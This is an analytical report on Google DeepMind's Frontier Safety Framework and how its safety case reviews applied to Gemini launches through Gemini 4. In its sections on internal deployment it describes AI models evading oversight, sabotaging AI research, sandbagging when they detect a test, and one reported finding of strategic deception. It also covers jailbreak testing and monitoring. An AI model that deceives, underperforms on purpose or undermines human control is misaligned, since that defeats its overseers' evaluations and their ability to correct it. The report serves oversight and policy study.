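# Google DeepMind's promise of safety case reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework

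## What Google DeepMind promised

The Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) is Google DeepMind's published set of rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. The Framework uses "severe" narrowly, for risks such as a model giving real help to someone preparing a biological attack, or speeding up AI research beyond what society can manage. Google deals with other harms under its general AI Principles.

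Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a document, according to a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

In version 3.0, Google promised that once a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, the company will release it only after an internal body has approved a written argument that the risks are acceptable. For models that can speed up or automate AI research, Google extended the rule to large-scale use by its own staff.

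### The thresholds

The rules are based on capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model at a CCL, "absent mitigation measures", "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Dragan, King and Dafoe explained in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that researchers set a CCL by tracing the routes through which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimal abilities it would need to play a part. Because a CCL describes a model without its safeguards, Google can find that a model has reached one and still release it if the safeguards are good enough. The promise concerns the argument that they are good enough.

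Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has CCLs in four main domains. Three cover misuse, where people use a model to do harm. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, which means changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. The fourth is machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building and improving AI models. Version 3.0 also has a section on misalignment, where a model undermines its operators' control, but Google labels that section exploratory and its CCLs illustrative.

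Google looks for these abilities with "early warning evaluations". Testers give the model extra tools and software so they don't underestimate what other people could build with it. An alert threshold is a score on these tests, set low enough to warn that a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to repeat the tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.0 has no such timetable. Google assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment (its first release to anyone outside the company), and later versions if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance.

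When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google must analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. It must write a safety case only once it determines that the model has reached the critical capability level (CCL), so the review depends on an earlier judgement that Google also makes.

### The wording of September 2025

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the blog post that announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google conducts "safety case reviews prior to external launches when relevant CCLs are reached". These reviews involve "detailed analyses demonstrating how risks have been reduced to manageable levels". They also wrote that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk" at advanced ML R&D levels, so Google was "expanding this approach to include such deployments".

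A footnote to section 1.5 of the Framework defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how Google has reduced the severe risks tied to a model's critical capability levels (CCLs) "to an appropriate level". Section 1.5 adds that the safety case "will be reviewed before deployment". Under section 2.1.2, which covers misuse, external deployments "take place only after the appropriate governance function determines" that the safety case for each CCL is adequate. Section 3.1.2 repeats this requirement for machine learning R&D and extends it to "large scale internal deployments". Version 3.0 does not define "large scale" or "governance function".

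Section 1.6, which summarises when Google will accept a risk, is looser than "only after". Under it, a model at a misuse CCL is acceptable "if, for example", the safeguards have lowered the danger to a level that Google considers "proportionate to the risk" and the protection of the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) meets a recommended standard or is otherwise adequate. Since section 1.6 is headed as a summary, the procedure in section 2.1.2 probably still binds, and the examples only illustrate it. Read literally, though, "for example" lets Google accept a model on other grounds that it does not describe. On either reading the list is open-ended, so an outsider cannot use it to show that Google has fallen short.

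Much of the promise predates September 2025. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) already made an adequate safety case a condition of "general availability deployment". The accompanying post, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), said such a deployment would occur "only if it is approved". Version 2.0 also counted ML R&D among the misuse domains, so a model able to automate AI research needed a safety case before general release. It did not need one before Google's own engineers used it, and Google DeepMind presented that requirement as new in version 3.0.

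Version 3.0 also replaced "general availability" with "external deployments", a change that Flynn and colleagues did not point out. In version 2.0, "general availability" meant public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. The rule therefore did not cover previews for a limited group of customers, which the new wording includes.

| Version | When Google needs a safety case | What has to wait for it | Who judges it |
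|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Under one of several illustrative levels of safeguards | Deployment, until the safeguards meet a set target | No body specified |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | At any misuse CCL, including ML R&D | General availability | "Appropriate corporate governance body" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | At any misuse or ML R&D CCL | All external deployment; for ML R&D also large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate governance function" |
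| 3.1 (April 2026) | At the same CCLs, as a supplement to a residual risk assessment | All external deployment; for ML R&D also high-risk internal deployment | "Appropriate governance function" |

In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model crossed the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or add further protocols. Version 2.0 said only that the response plan "may" involve a hold. Version 3.0 does not mention pausing development, and its section 1.6 makes the deployment safeguards a condition of release but "not further development". However, Google also dropped version 2.0's caveat that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

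### How a review would run

Suppose Google has trained a new model, and its evaluations show that the model has reached CBRN uplift level 1. By definition, a model at this level gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift means that the model helps these actors do more than they could without generative AI.

Google first builds safeguards aimed at that ability. The Framework's suggestions include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, closing abusive accounts, detecting and patching jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals), verifying users' identities and paying outsiders who find vulnerabilities. Staff then test the safeguards with automated tests and red teams (people who act as attackers), and compare the results with how they expect a real attack to unfold. They repeat this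 building and testing, and develop the safety case from it. Google DeepMind listed five factors that the case "could take into account".

In an invented example of the first of these, testers make 1,000 dangerous requests. The model gives useful help with 700 of them when it has no safeguards and with 14 when it does. The difference is evidence of how much the safeguards have reduced the risk.

The second factor is what could go wrong after the assessment. Someone may bypass or disable the safeguards, or the model may become more capable, for example when a user connects it to better tools. A good test score is weaker evidence if either is likely.

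The next factor is the scope of the deployment. A private trial with twenty vetted biologists needs less protection than an app open to everyone, so the same safeguards might be enough for the trial but not for the app.

Google may then consider its competitors' models. Suppose a rival's public model has reached the same CCL and gives useful help with 300 of the 1,000 requests, while Google's safeguards are a good deal worse than in the first example and let 150 through. Letting 150 through would be hard to defend on its own, but the comparison gives Google an argument for release even though its safeguards are no better. An attacker could already get more help from the rival's model, so Google's launch is, in the Framework's words, "less likely to materially increase risk".

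The comparison makes sense because holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is easily available. But this holds only if the two models are close in ability, since an attacker who fails with a competitor's model may succeed with a better one. Two developers with poor safeguards could also each cite the other as justification. Version 3.0 sets no minimum standard that a competitor's safeguards must meet to count. Its security criteria include a similar comparison, under which protection of the weights may be adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google considers competitors only when it weighs the safeguards. They don't affect whether a model has reached the CCL, because Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI.

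The last factor is the number of recorded attempts to misuse models at this level. Google needs stronger safeguards if there have been many, though weaker ones may be enough if there have been few.

Once the safety case is written, the governance function decides whether it is adequate, meaning that the evidence shows "the increase in likelihood of severe harm has been reduced to an acceptable level". This test applies to each CCL separately, so a model that had also reached the cyber threshold would need an adequate case there too. If the governance function finds a case inadequate, the external launch cannot go ahead. The Framework sets no procedure for what happens next, but the obvious course is to strengthen the safeguards or propose a narrower release. Meanwhile, Google may keep developing the model, and its staff may use it because this is a misuse CCL.

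After launch, Google monitors how people use the model. Under version 2.0, it "will" update the safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models. Version 3.0 weakens this to "may" if monitoring shows the need, but adds a requirement that any material update go back to the governance function.

### What Google left open

Google did not promise to publish a safety case or to announce that one exists. It does aim to share relevant information with government authorities if a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This would rarely apply to models launched after passing the review, because Google would consider their risks mitigated.

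The framework does not name a reviewer for safety cases. Version 2.0 listed three bodies that might approve response plans: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It did not say which of them, if any, would judge safety cases, and version 3.0 omits the names. Outsiders have no guaranteed part in the decision, though Google may involve external experts and governments "where appropriate".

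The Framework also doesn't put a number on the "acceptable level" of severe harm, which could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Google DeepMind conceded that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and must involve "balancing safety with innovation". The earliest version came closer to a measurable limit. Under its safety case option, Google would set a robustness target in advance, aimed at keeping incidents "below a prespecified amount", and deploy only once the safeguards had met it. That option was one of several given as illustrations, and Google dropped the target when it made the safety case compulsory.

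Version 3.0 had no acceptance criteria for misalignment. Its two critical capability levels for misalignment described a model good enough at reasoning about its own situation and evading oversight that Google could not rule out that it would undermine human control. These levels were "intended for illustration only", so reaching one would not have triggered a safety case review.

### What version 3.1 changed for external launches

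Under version 3.0, the assessment of the safeguards "takes the form of a safety case". Google changed this in April 2026. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the assessment is a residual risk assessment, a judgement of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and it is "supplemented with a safety case" where a model has reached a CCL. The five factors moved to the residual risk assessment. The governance function now decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, "including a safety case where a CCL has been reached".

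For a model at a CCL, the practical difference may be small, since the model still needs a safety case before release and the same unnamed body still reviews it. But that body used to rule on whether the safety case was adequate, and now it rules on the level of risk, with the safety case as one of the documents it considers.

There are two documents because of a new, lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which marks a risk of "significant but not severe" harm. The GovAI researcher notes that a TCL is a level of danger in its own right, unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a CCL may be near. A model that reaches a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case, and the governance function must accept the risk before external release. The pre-release review therefore covers more models, with a less demanding document for those added.

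One of the two TCLs covers CBRN attacks of less than severe scale. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, repeats the first of the old misalignment CCLs almost word for word. The second misalignment CCL no longer appears. This change partly fills the gap in version 3.0, because the threshold now has acceptance criteria. It also makes clear that a model judged capable of evading basic oversight does not require a safety case for that reason alone.

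Some of the rewording is stricter. "If, for example" has become "if", so the acceptance criteria now read as conditions. The example for the first of the five factors also changed, from tests showing a risk "substantially lower" than that of an unguarded model to attackers being "unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards".

A new footnote, however, lets Google skip the capability assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as a release to a few trusted testers. The governance function must first find the residual risk acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL", Google's shorthand for either kind of threshold. This is reasonable, because reviewers assume the worst about the model and ask whether so small a group could do serious damage with it. The footnote still requires a safety case "where a CCL has been reached", but it is hard to see how Google would know that about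 a model it has not assessed. The glossary's definition of low-risk also extends beyond a few testers to "small scale and private releases restricted to particular external groups or organizations", and it sets no maximum size.

The change log at the back of version 3.1 does not mention the footnote or the new role of the safety case, unless the entry "more detail on our risk management process" covers both. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026) classed that entry as editorial and gave more weight to the TCLs and the tougher security standard for misuse CCLs. The changes he classed as editorial matter at least as much for the promise about launches.

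Version 3.1 appears to be still in force. It is the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's website, and Rijo found no later one there in late September 2026. Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise has separate CCL and TCL assessments. Version 3.0 committed Google to updating the Framework at least once a year, but Version 3.1 commits it only to a yearly review, so the current text could remain in force longer than its predecessors did.

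## External launches from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 4

Google promises a safety case review only for a model that has reached a CCL, so whether a launch kept the promise depends first on which CCLs, if any, Google found the model had reached. Google publicly described such a review when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, seven weeks before version 3.0 of the framework.

### The precedent of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

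Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Under version 2.0 of the Framework, then in force, a model reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so make that actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold and that the company needed further study to decide whether it had reached the CCL.

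The main evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios as if they were attackers with few resources. They estimated how much Deep Think would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some stages of an attack. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that Google reported. But its written answers did not consistently get an attacker past all the hardest steps, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice.

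Google ran these tests without the new safeguards, then launched the model with the safeguards in place. Google blocked dangerous answers both in the model and in the surrounding system, and limited how often people could use the model. An automated monitor flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, and Google could close the accounts of serious abusers. Red teams attacked the safeguards with jailbreaks written for single questions and with universal jailbreaks that work on many. Security for the model's weights already met the standard that version 2.0 recommended for this CCL.

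Part of Google's argument was that building such a weapon takes a long time, so an attacker would have to return to the model repeatedly, which would give the safeguards more chances to catch the attempt. This is plausible for an attacker who needs help throughout, but weaker for one who is stuck on only one step or who spreads the questions over many accounts.

Google DeepMind wrote in the card that it had developed "an internal safety case" from the safeguards and the red-team results, and that its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed it before launch. The card includes neither the safety case nor jailbreak success rates. Google wrote "reviewed" rather than "approved", but the same council makes release decisions, so it presumably accepted the argument. By naming the reviewing body and stating that the review came before launch, Google disclosed more than the Framework requires.

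Google did all this for a model that it had not found to be at the CCL. It introduced the sentence about the safety case with "As per the Frontier Safety Framework", as if the framework required one even before Google knew whether the model had reached the CCL. By November, later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

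### Gemini 3 Pro and the recalibrated alert threshold

Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, eight weeks after version 3.0 of the framework, and was the first major launch under the new promise. Google found that the model had reached none of the CCLs, so no safety case was due and the launch did not test the promise. How Google reached that finding therefore matters more than what it did afterwards.

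Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL, and kept its safeguards in place. To judge how far AI could cut the cost of an attack, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase would have cost the attackers. It then tested the model on challenges at the level of an experienced professional. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, where Deep Think had solved four, but it solved none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish.

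The model had solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the older set, which left little room to measure further progress, so the assessment relied heavily on the newer set. But solving a challenge from start to finish is a high bar for a CCL that concerns help to human attackers, who can do part of the work themselves. Google DeepMind had made this point about the older set in August: "even partial automation of these key skills could mean fewer resources are needed". The score of zero out of 13 on the newer set shows that the model could not complete those attacks alone, but it does not rule out substantial help with parts of them.

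Google DeepMind found the model more effective at harmful manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model was below the alert threshold, and Google calls its work in this area exploratory.

Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold for CBRN, which the older Deep Think had reached in August. This result is harder to interpret because version 3.0 of the framework changed what the threshold measured between the two assessments.

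| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered by the CCL | Low-resourced | Low to medium resourced |
| Harm covered by the CCL | Substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Multiple-choice tests | Better than earlier Gemini models on every reported benchmark | Further gains in laboratory biology, no significant change in virology troubleshooting |
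| Expert red-teaming | Substantial uplift over web searches in some stages | Minimal uplift over the web, mostly time saved |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |
| CCL | Not ruled out at first, later judged not reached | Not reached |

Google wrote that its earlier method had focused mainly on what a model can do in isolation, whereas the new one is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". There is a good case for this, since a model can know a great deal of biology and still add little danger if the same facts are on the web. The experts found Gemini 3 Pro's answers accurate but seldom new or detailed enough to act on. Outside testers of the model's chemical and biological abilities reported that it might save trained users time, but that it was of minimal use to less trained ones and sometimes a hindrance.

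Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. Such a trial is a much closer test of real harm than a quiz, though this one used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The less charitable reading is that the new model did not reach the threshold because Google had rewritten the threshold two months before the launch. The model scored better in laboratory biology than the earlier one. Oddly, experts also found minimal uplift from this stronger model after finding substantial uplift from the weaker one. The most likely explanation is that the scenarios or the standard of comparison changed along with the threshold. For instance, the experts' August estimates included time savings, but in November Google judged time savings insufficient to add expected harm at severe scale.

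Google could settle the matter by scoring both models against both versions of the threshold, but its summary of the results gives each model's score against only one. Outsiders cannot make the comparison themselves because Google withheld the details of its August threat models to prevent misuse. They also have little information about the external tests. Google did not name the testers, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained.

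The recalibration made less difference in practice than it might have, because Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution and an alert alone would not have required a safety case. But in August, Google's response to an alert had led to a safety case, and under the new threshold Google never began such a response for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), issued on 19 February 2026, described the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on a website that tracks changes in companies' policies, Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL. This was the same result as for its predecessor, and it did not require a review.

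Version 3.1 of the Framework took effect in April, followed by a series of Flash models with model cards dated 19 May (3.5 Flash), 21 July (3.6), 13 August (3.7) and 2 September (3.8). With releases so close together, it matters when Google thinks a new version needs its own assessment. The cards also build on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, for example, refers readers to the 3.7 card for its evaluation approach and safety policies.

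### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. The public could not use it yet. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google was first giving it to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. AFP (2026) also reported, in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, that Google was withholding its most powerful model for the time being. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that AI Ultra subscribers would get access once Google was convinced that the model was robust enough.

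That took 13 days, and Google DeepMind opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. The model card has the same date. The company's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed two hours after the launch announcement.

Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) weakly supports this. Google assessed the model against the CCLs in all three misuse domains, but the report's chapter on misuse safeguards covers only cybersecurity and CBRN. However, Google had also kept safeguards in both areas for Gemini 3 Pro, which it judged to be below both CCLs.

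The assessment appears more thorough than Deep Think's. Google devoted eight pages to testing the safeguards, with separate sections on their coverage and on how well they withstand jailbreaks of differing severity. The CBRN chapter also covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model detects it is being tested and holds back. If that happened, a low score would be weak evidence of the model's real abilities, and Google would have more reason to leave open whether the model had reached the CCL.

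Such tests provide evidence for a safety case, but they are not the launch decision itself. No heading in the report's misuse chapters refers to a safety case, a residual risk assessment or the body that approved the launch. Headings alone don't show whether Google wrote a safety case or when anyone reviewed it, and Google never promised to publish one.

Argon was released first to Fairwind partners and then to the public. Partner access also counts as external deployment, so if Argon needed a safety case, the governance function had to accept it before the first partner used the model. Approval between 30 September and 13 October would have been too late for the partner release, even though it came before the public one.

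For the earlier release, Google could also rely on a footnote in version 3.1 that waives the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments. The footnote seems intended for releases such as a programme for vetted defenders, and Google lists Fairwind among its safety and security measures.

If partners have the "guardrail-free" access described in Kovacs's headline, Google cannot argue that the model would refuse a dangerous cyber request. Its argument has to rest on who the partners are, how well they protect their accounts and whether Google would notice misuse. A stolen login at a partner would then be more dangerous than one belonging to an ordinary customer. But the access also helps defenders, who need time to repair critical vulnerabilities before attackers have similar tools. Google said that Argon had found one in software that hospitals use worldwide.

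The footnote could not have covered the general release. From 13 October, compliance depended on either a safety case or the view that Argon had not "reached" a CCL.

### Whether "cannot rule out" counts as "reached"

Google DeepMind explained the designation in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It includes a safety margin in its judgements because its tests and threat models have limits. If it cannot exclude the possibility that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and says it will "mitigate accordingly". The passage does not mention a safety case.

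Read literally, the promise does not cover such a model, because being unable to rule something out is different from finding it. Google could also defend the distinction by arguing that evaluators under pressure to launch might hesitate to use the label if it automatically triggered the full procedure.

The literal reading has an awkward result under version 3.1. A model that might be at the CBRN CCL has very probably passed the lower Tracked Capability Level for CBRN, so it would need a residual risk assessment anyway. Cyber attacks have no such lower level, so a model that might be capable of severe cyber harm would seem to need neither document under the rules tied to these thresholds, even though it could be more dangerous than a model at the CBRN tracked level.

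Google's handling of Deep Think supports the opposite view. Google prepared a safety case for that model, citing the Framework as the reason, although it had not decided whether the model was at the CCL. It has good reason to do the same for later models. To establish that a model has reached a CCL, Google has to show that the model would add to expected harm on a severe scale, and it will rarely have conclusive evidence of that before a launch. It reached an answer on Deep Think only after the model was in use. If Google waited for certainty, the review would often come after the release it was supposed to control, and a company could put off the review indefinitely by leaving its assessment unfinished.

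So the broader reading makes more sense of the promise, and Google has acted on that reading once, though the text does not require it to do so again. If Google released Argon without a safety case, it would fall short of its own precedent but could still argue that it had kept to the wording.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and made it available on 10 November. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list had no entry for it, though it included a card dated 5 November for another new model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The list therefore had no finding on whether Carbon had reached a misuse CCL, and without one an outsider cannot tell whether a review was due.

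A missing card is not in itself a breach, because the promise concerns an internal decision. Google may have reported on Carbon elsewhere or considered it close enough to Argon for the same assessment to apply. If it relied on Argon's assessment, the uncertainty about Argon's CBRN and cyber abilities would also apply to Carbon. Google would also need some evidence that the safeguards work as well on Carbon, because a jailbreak that fails against one model may succeed against another.

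## Deployments inside Google

The safeguards for external launches are meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model. But a model that can help build other AI systems may be dangerous before any outsider has access to it, because its first users may be the engineers building its successor.

Google DeepMind gave two reasons in version 3.0 that apply inside the company. Models skilled at AI research may also be better able to undermine human control, and developers may be tempted to deploy them more widely, which would increase the risk. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind added that AI progress could become too fast for human oversight to keep up, and that greater reliance on AI in research would give "a highly capable but untrusted AI assistant" the chance to subtly subvert the work.

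These two dangers make each other worse. If a model writes much of the code for its successor's safety tests, and that code has a serious flaw, whether through error or because the model is misaligned, Google might trust the successor because of false results. The faster the work goes, the less time staff have to find the flaw. Google did not try to quantify such scenarios, since they are abstract and have no historical precedent, so it set the thresholds by overall judgement.

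Since only the ML R&D thresholds require a safety case for internal use, Google's staff can use a model at the CBRN or cyber CCL without one. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind explained that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal with misuse by insiders. That is a fair answer for CBRN, where an employee would also have to build and use a weapon. It is less convincing for cyber attacks, because an AI agent with severe cyber abilities could do damage on an internal network without any employee intending it, and background checks would not prevent that.

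### Acceleration and automation

A model reaches ML R&D acceleration level 1 when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches ML R&D automation level 1 when it could take over everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, for roughly the same total cost. Google did not change either definition in version 3.1.

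Google has not said how large a speed-up counts as substantial, or which years set the historical rate. "Any team" could mean at least one team, in which case a model could reach automation level 1 by replacing a group that does fairly routine work. If it means every team, a model would have to be able to replace even the most inventive group, and Google would reach the threshold much later. The definition also has a cost condition, so a model that does a team's work for ten times the team's budget does not count.

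Google recommends protecting the weights more strongly at these levels than at the misuse CCLs. It uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute, and recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, compared with level 2 for misuse in version 3.0. A thief with a model at automation level 1 and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond the other CCLs. Google expects acceleration, by contrast, to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", which makes the weights alone less valuable to a thief.

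The safety case also has to treat the model as a possible adversary. Google suggests safeguards such as limits on what the model can do, monitoring, audits and alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. The listed factors do not include a comparison with competitors' models, although that comparison can count in favour of a launch at a misuse CCL. This omission makes sense, because a rival's poorly guarded model does not make Google's own model safer to rely on.

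### Whether a review can come before the use

Under the definition of acceleration level 1, a model may reach the threshold only through the large-scale use that was supposed to wait for a review. Suppose Google finishes a model in January, thousands of its researchers start using it in February, and by August the model has doubled the rate of AI progress. The model has now reached the threshold. Read literally, version 3.0 required nothing of Google in February, and by August the company could only suspend the use or review it late. The same problem would arise with the next model, however capable, because it would start with no record of use.

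Google DeepMind does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does, so it could reasonably reply that it can use data on its own progress, as well as tests, to judge whether a model is near a threshold. It can base the alert threshold on the same data. If researchers' output had risen noticeably by April, Google could start on the safety case then. Version 3.0 also had Google determine whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, which allows for a forecast, but version 3.1 omits that phrase.

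The reply works best if the speed-up builds gradually and Google measures it well. Even in that case, April is two months after the deployment began, and an alert requires only an analysis and a response plan. Automation level 1 is more useful as an early warning because it depends on what a model can do, which Google can test before staff start using it, although a model could double the output of many teams without being able to replace any of them.

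Google's timetable for assessments adds to the difficulty. Google has to assess a new frontier model by its first external deployment, but has set no deadline for internal use. It conducts parts of the process throughout development, so it may well find a problem early. But if it kept a model inside the company for six months, staff could use it widely for most of that time before the assessment was due.

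### From "large-scale" to "high-risk"

Google did not define "large scale" in version 3.0, so it could have meant the number of employees, the amount of computing power or something else. Google DeepMind defines the "high-risk internal deployments" of version 3.1 as releases to employees for uses "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", such as building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D.

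The new term also covers small but dangerous projects. For example, if five engineers wanted to use such a model to rebuild the software that controls access to Google's model weights, few people would call that a large-scale deployment, but under version 3.1 the engineers would have to wait for approval.

Version 3.1 may also drop some very large deployments. Suppose 50,000 employees use the same model to write ordinary code for maps and email. Version 3.0 would almost certainly have covered this. Version 3.1 covers it only if Google thinks the work could enable a severe threat. It arguably could, because a misaligned model might leave similar weaknesses in many products at once, but Google could also reasonably class the work as routine.

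On balance, the new term fits the danger better. The ML R&D thresholds are meant to catch exactly the case of a small group automating AI research, and Google can no longer avoid a review by keeping the group small. But the new test depends more on Google's own judgement. Under version 3.0 an employee could at least have counted users, although the count would not have settled much because that version set no number.

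Both versions exempt "further development", but Google has also not said where that ends and internal deployment begins. If one model grades the answers used to train another, Google is developing the second model and deploying the first. The sensible reading is that this counts as automating ML R&D and so needs approval, but a company under time pressure could call the whole process development.

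### Stealth and situational awareness

Since version 3.1, part of the internal rule has also applied to models below the ML R&D CCLs. A model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL when it has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs.

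The governance function must accept the residual risk of a model at this level before any high-risk internal deployment, just as before an external release. Google will also carry out periodic assessments, which may cover the model's behavioural tendencies, its capabilities and the strength of Google's defences. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Google DeepMind did not set an interval for the assessments.

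Google may accept the risk because its safeguards are good enough, or because the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for a material risk of significant harm. Evidence about propensities is less reliable at this threshold, because a model with strong situational awareness may recognise a test and behave well only during it. Safeguards that hold even if the model is misaligned would be a firmer basis for approval.

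### The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro

Google found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither ML R&D CCL. Its main evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that take human engineers several hours each. Google left out two tasks that need internet access and ran the model 24 times on each of the other five, for up to two hours per run. It then repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs and, for most tasks, took the best score in each sample, which favours the model and so makes a low result more reassuring.

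Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. Google DeepMind described the overall score as "substantially below the alert threshold" but did not say how far below.

Google used the same score to conclude that the model had not reached acceleration level 1. It reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly even there is unlikely to speed up their work overall. In practice, Google treated acceleration as testable in advance, which eases the timing problem. But RE-Bench measures a model working alone, while Google expects acceleration to come from models built into researchers' workflows. A model that fails to finish a task by itself may still save a researcher half a day on it. Data on the pace of Google's own research would have helped, but Google's account of the ML R&D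 results includes none.

Google also tested the abilities behind the exploratory misalignment threshold, which is now the TCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. In many cases it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, and these results are well short of that. Google ran the tests on a similar earlier version of the model and expected the final version to perform about the same.

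Outside testers examined the danger of using Gemini 3 Pro inside Google. They found that it was better able to sabotage AI research than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They judged it unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm on its own through such sabotage during internal deployment, and Google's experts agreed.

A more worrying finding was that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. That argument was sound for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google cannot keep using it as models improve in these areas.

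Monitoring is one alternative, if people can follow what a model writes as it reasons. Google rated 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. These figures support monitoring, though a clear and informative transcript can still leave out something important.

### The evidence on Gemini 4

In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that AI was automating some components of the work while "humans remain involved". The first finding suggests that Argon had not reached acceleration level 1. Humans' continued involvement is weaker evidence that it had not reached automation level 1, because a model could replace one team while people still did the rest.

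Partial automation can speed up research only a little at first and then a lot. If a model does 40 days' worth of a 100-day research project ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. If the model does 90 days' worth at the same speed, the project takes 19 days, and research is more than five times as fast. Past progress is therefore a poor guide to how close the threshold is, and Google would learn more by tracking which parts of the work still need people.

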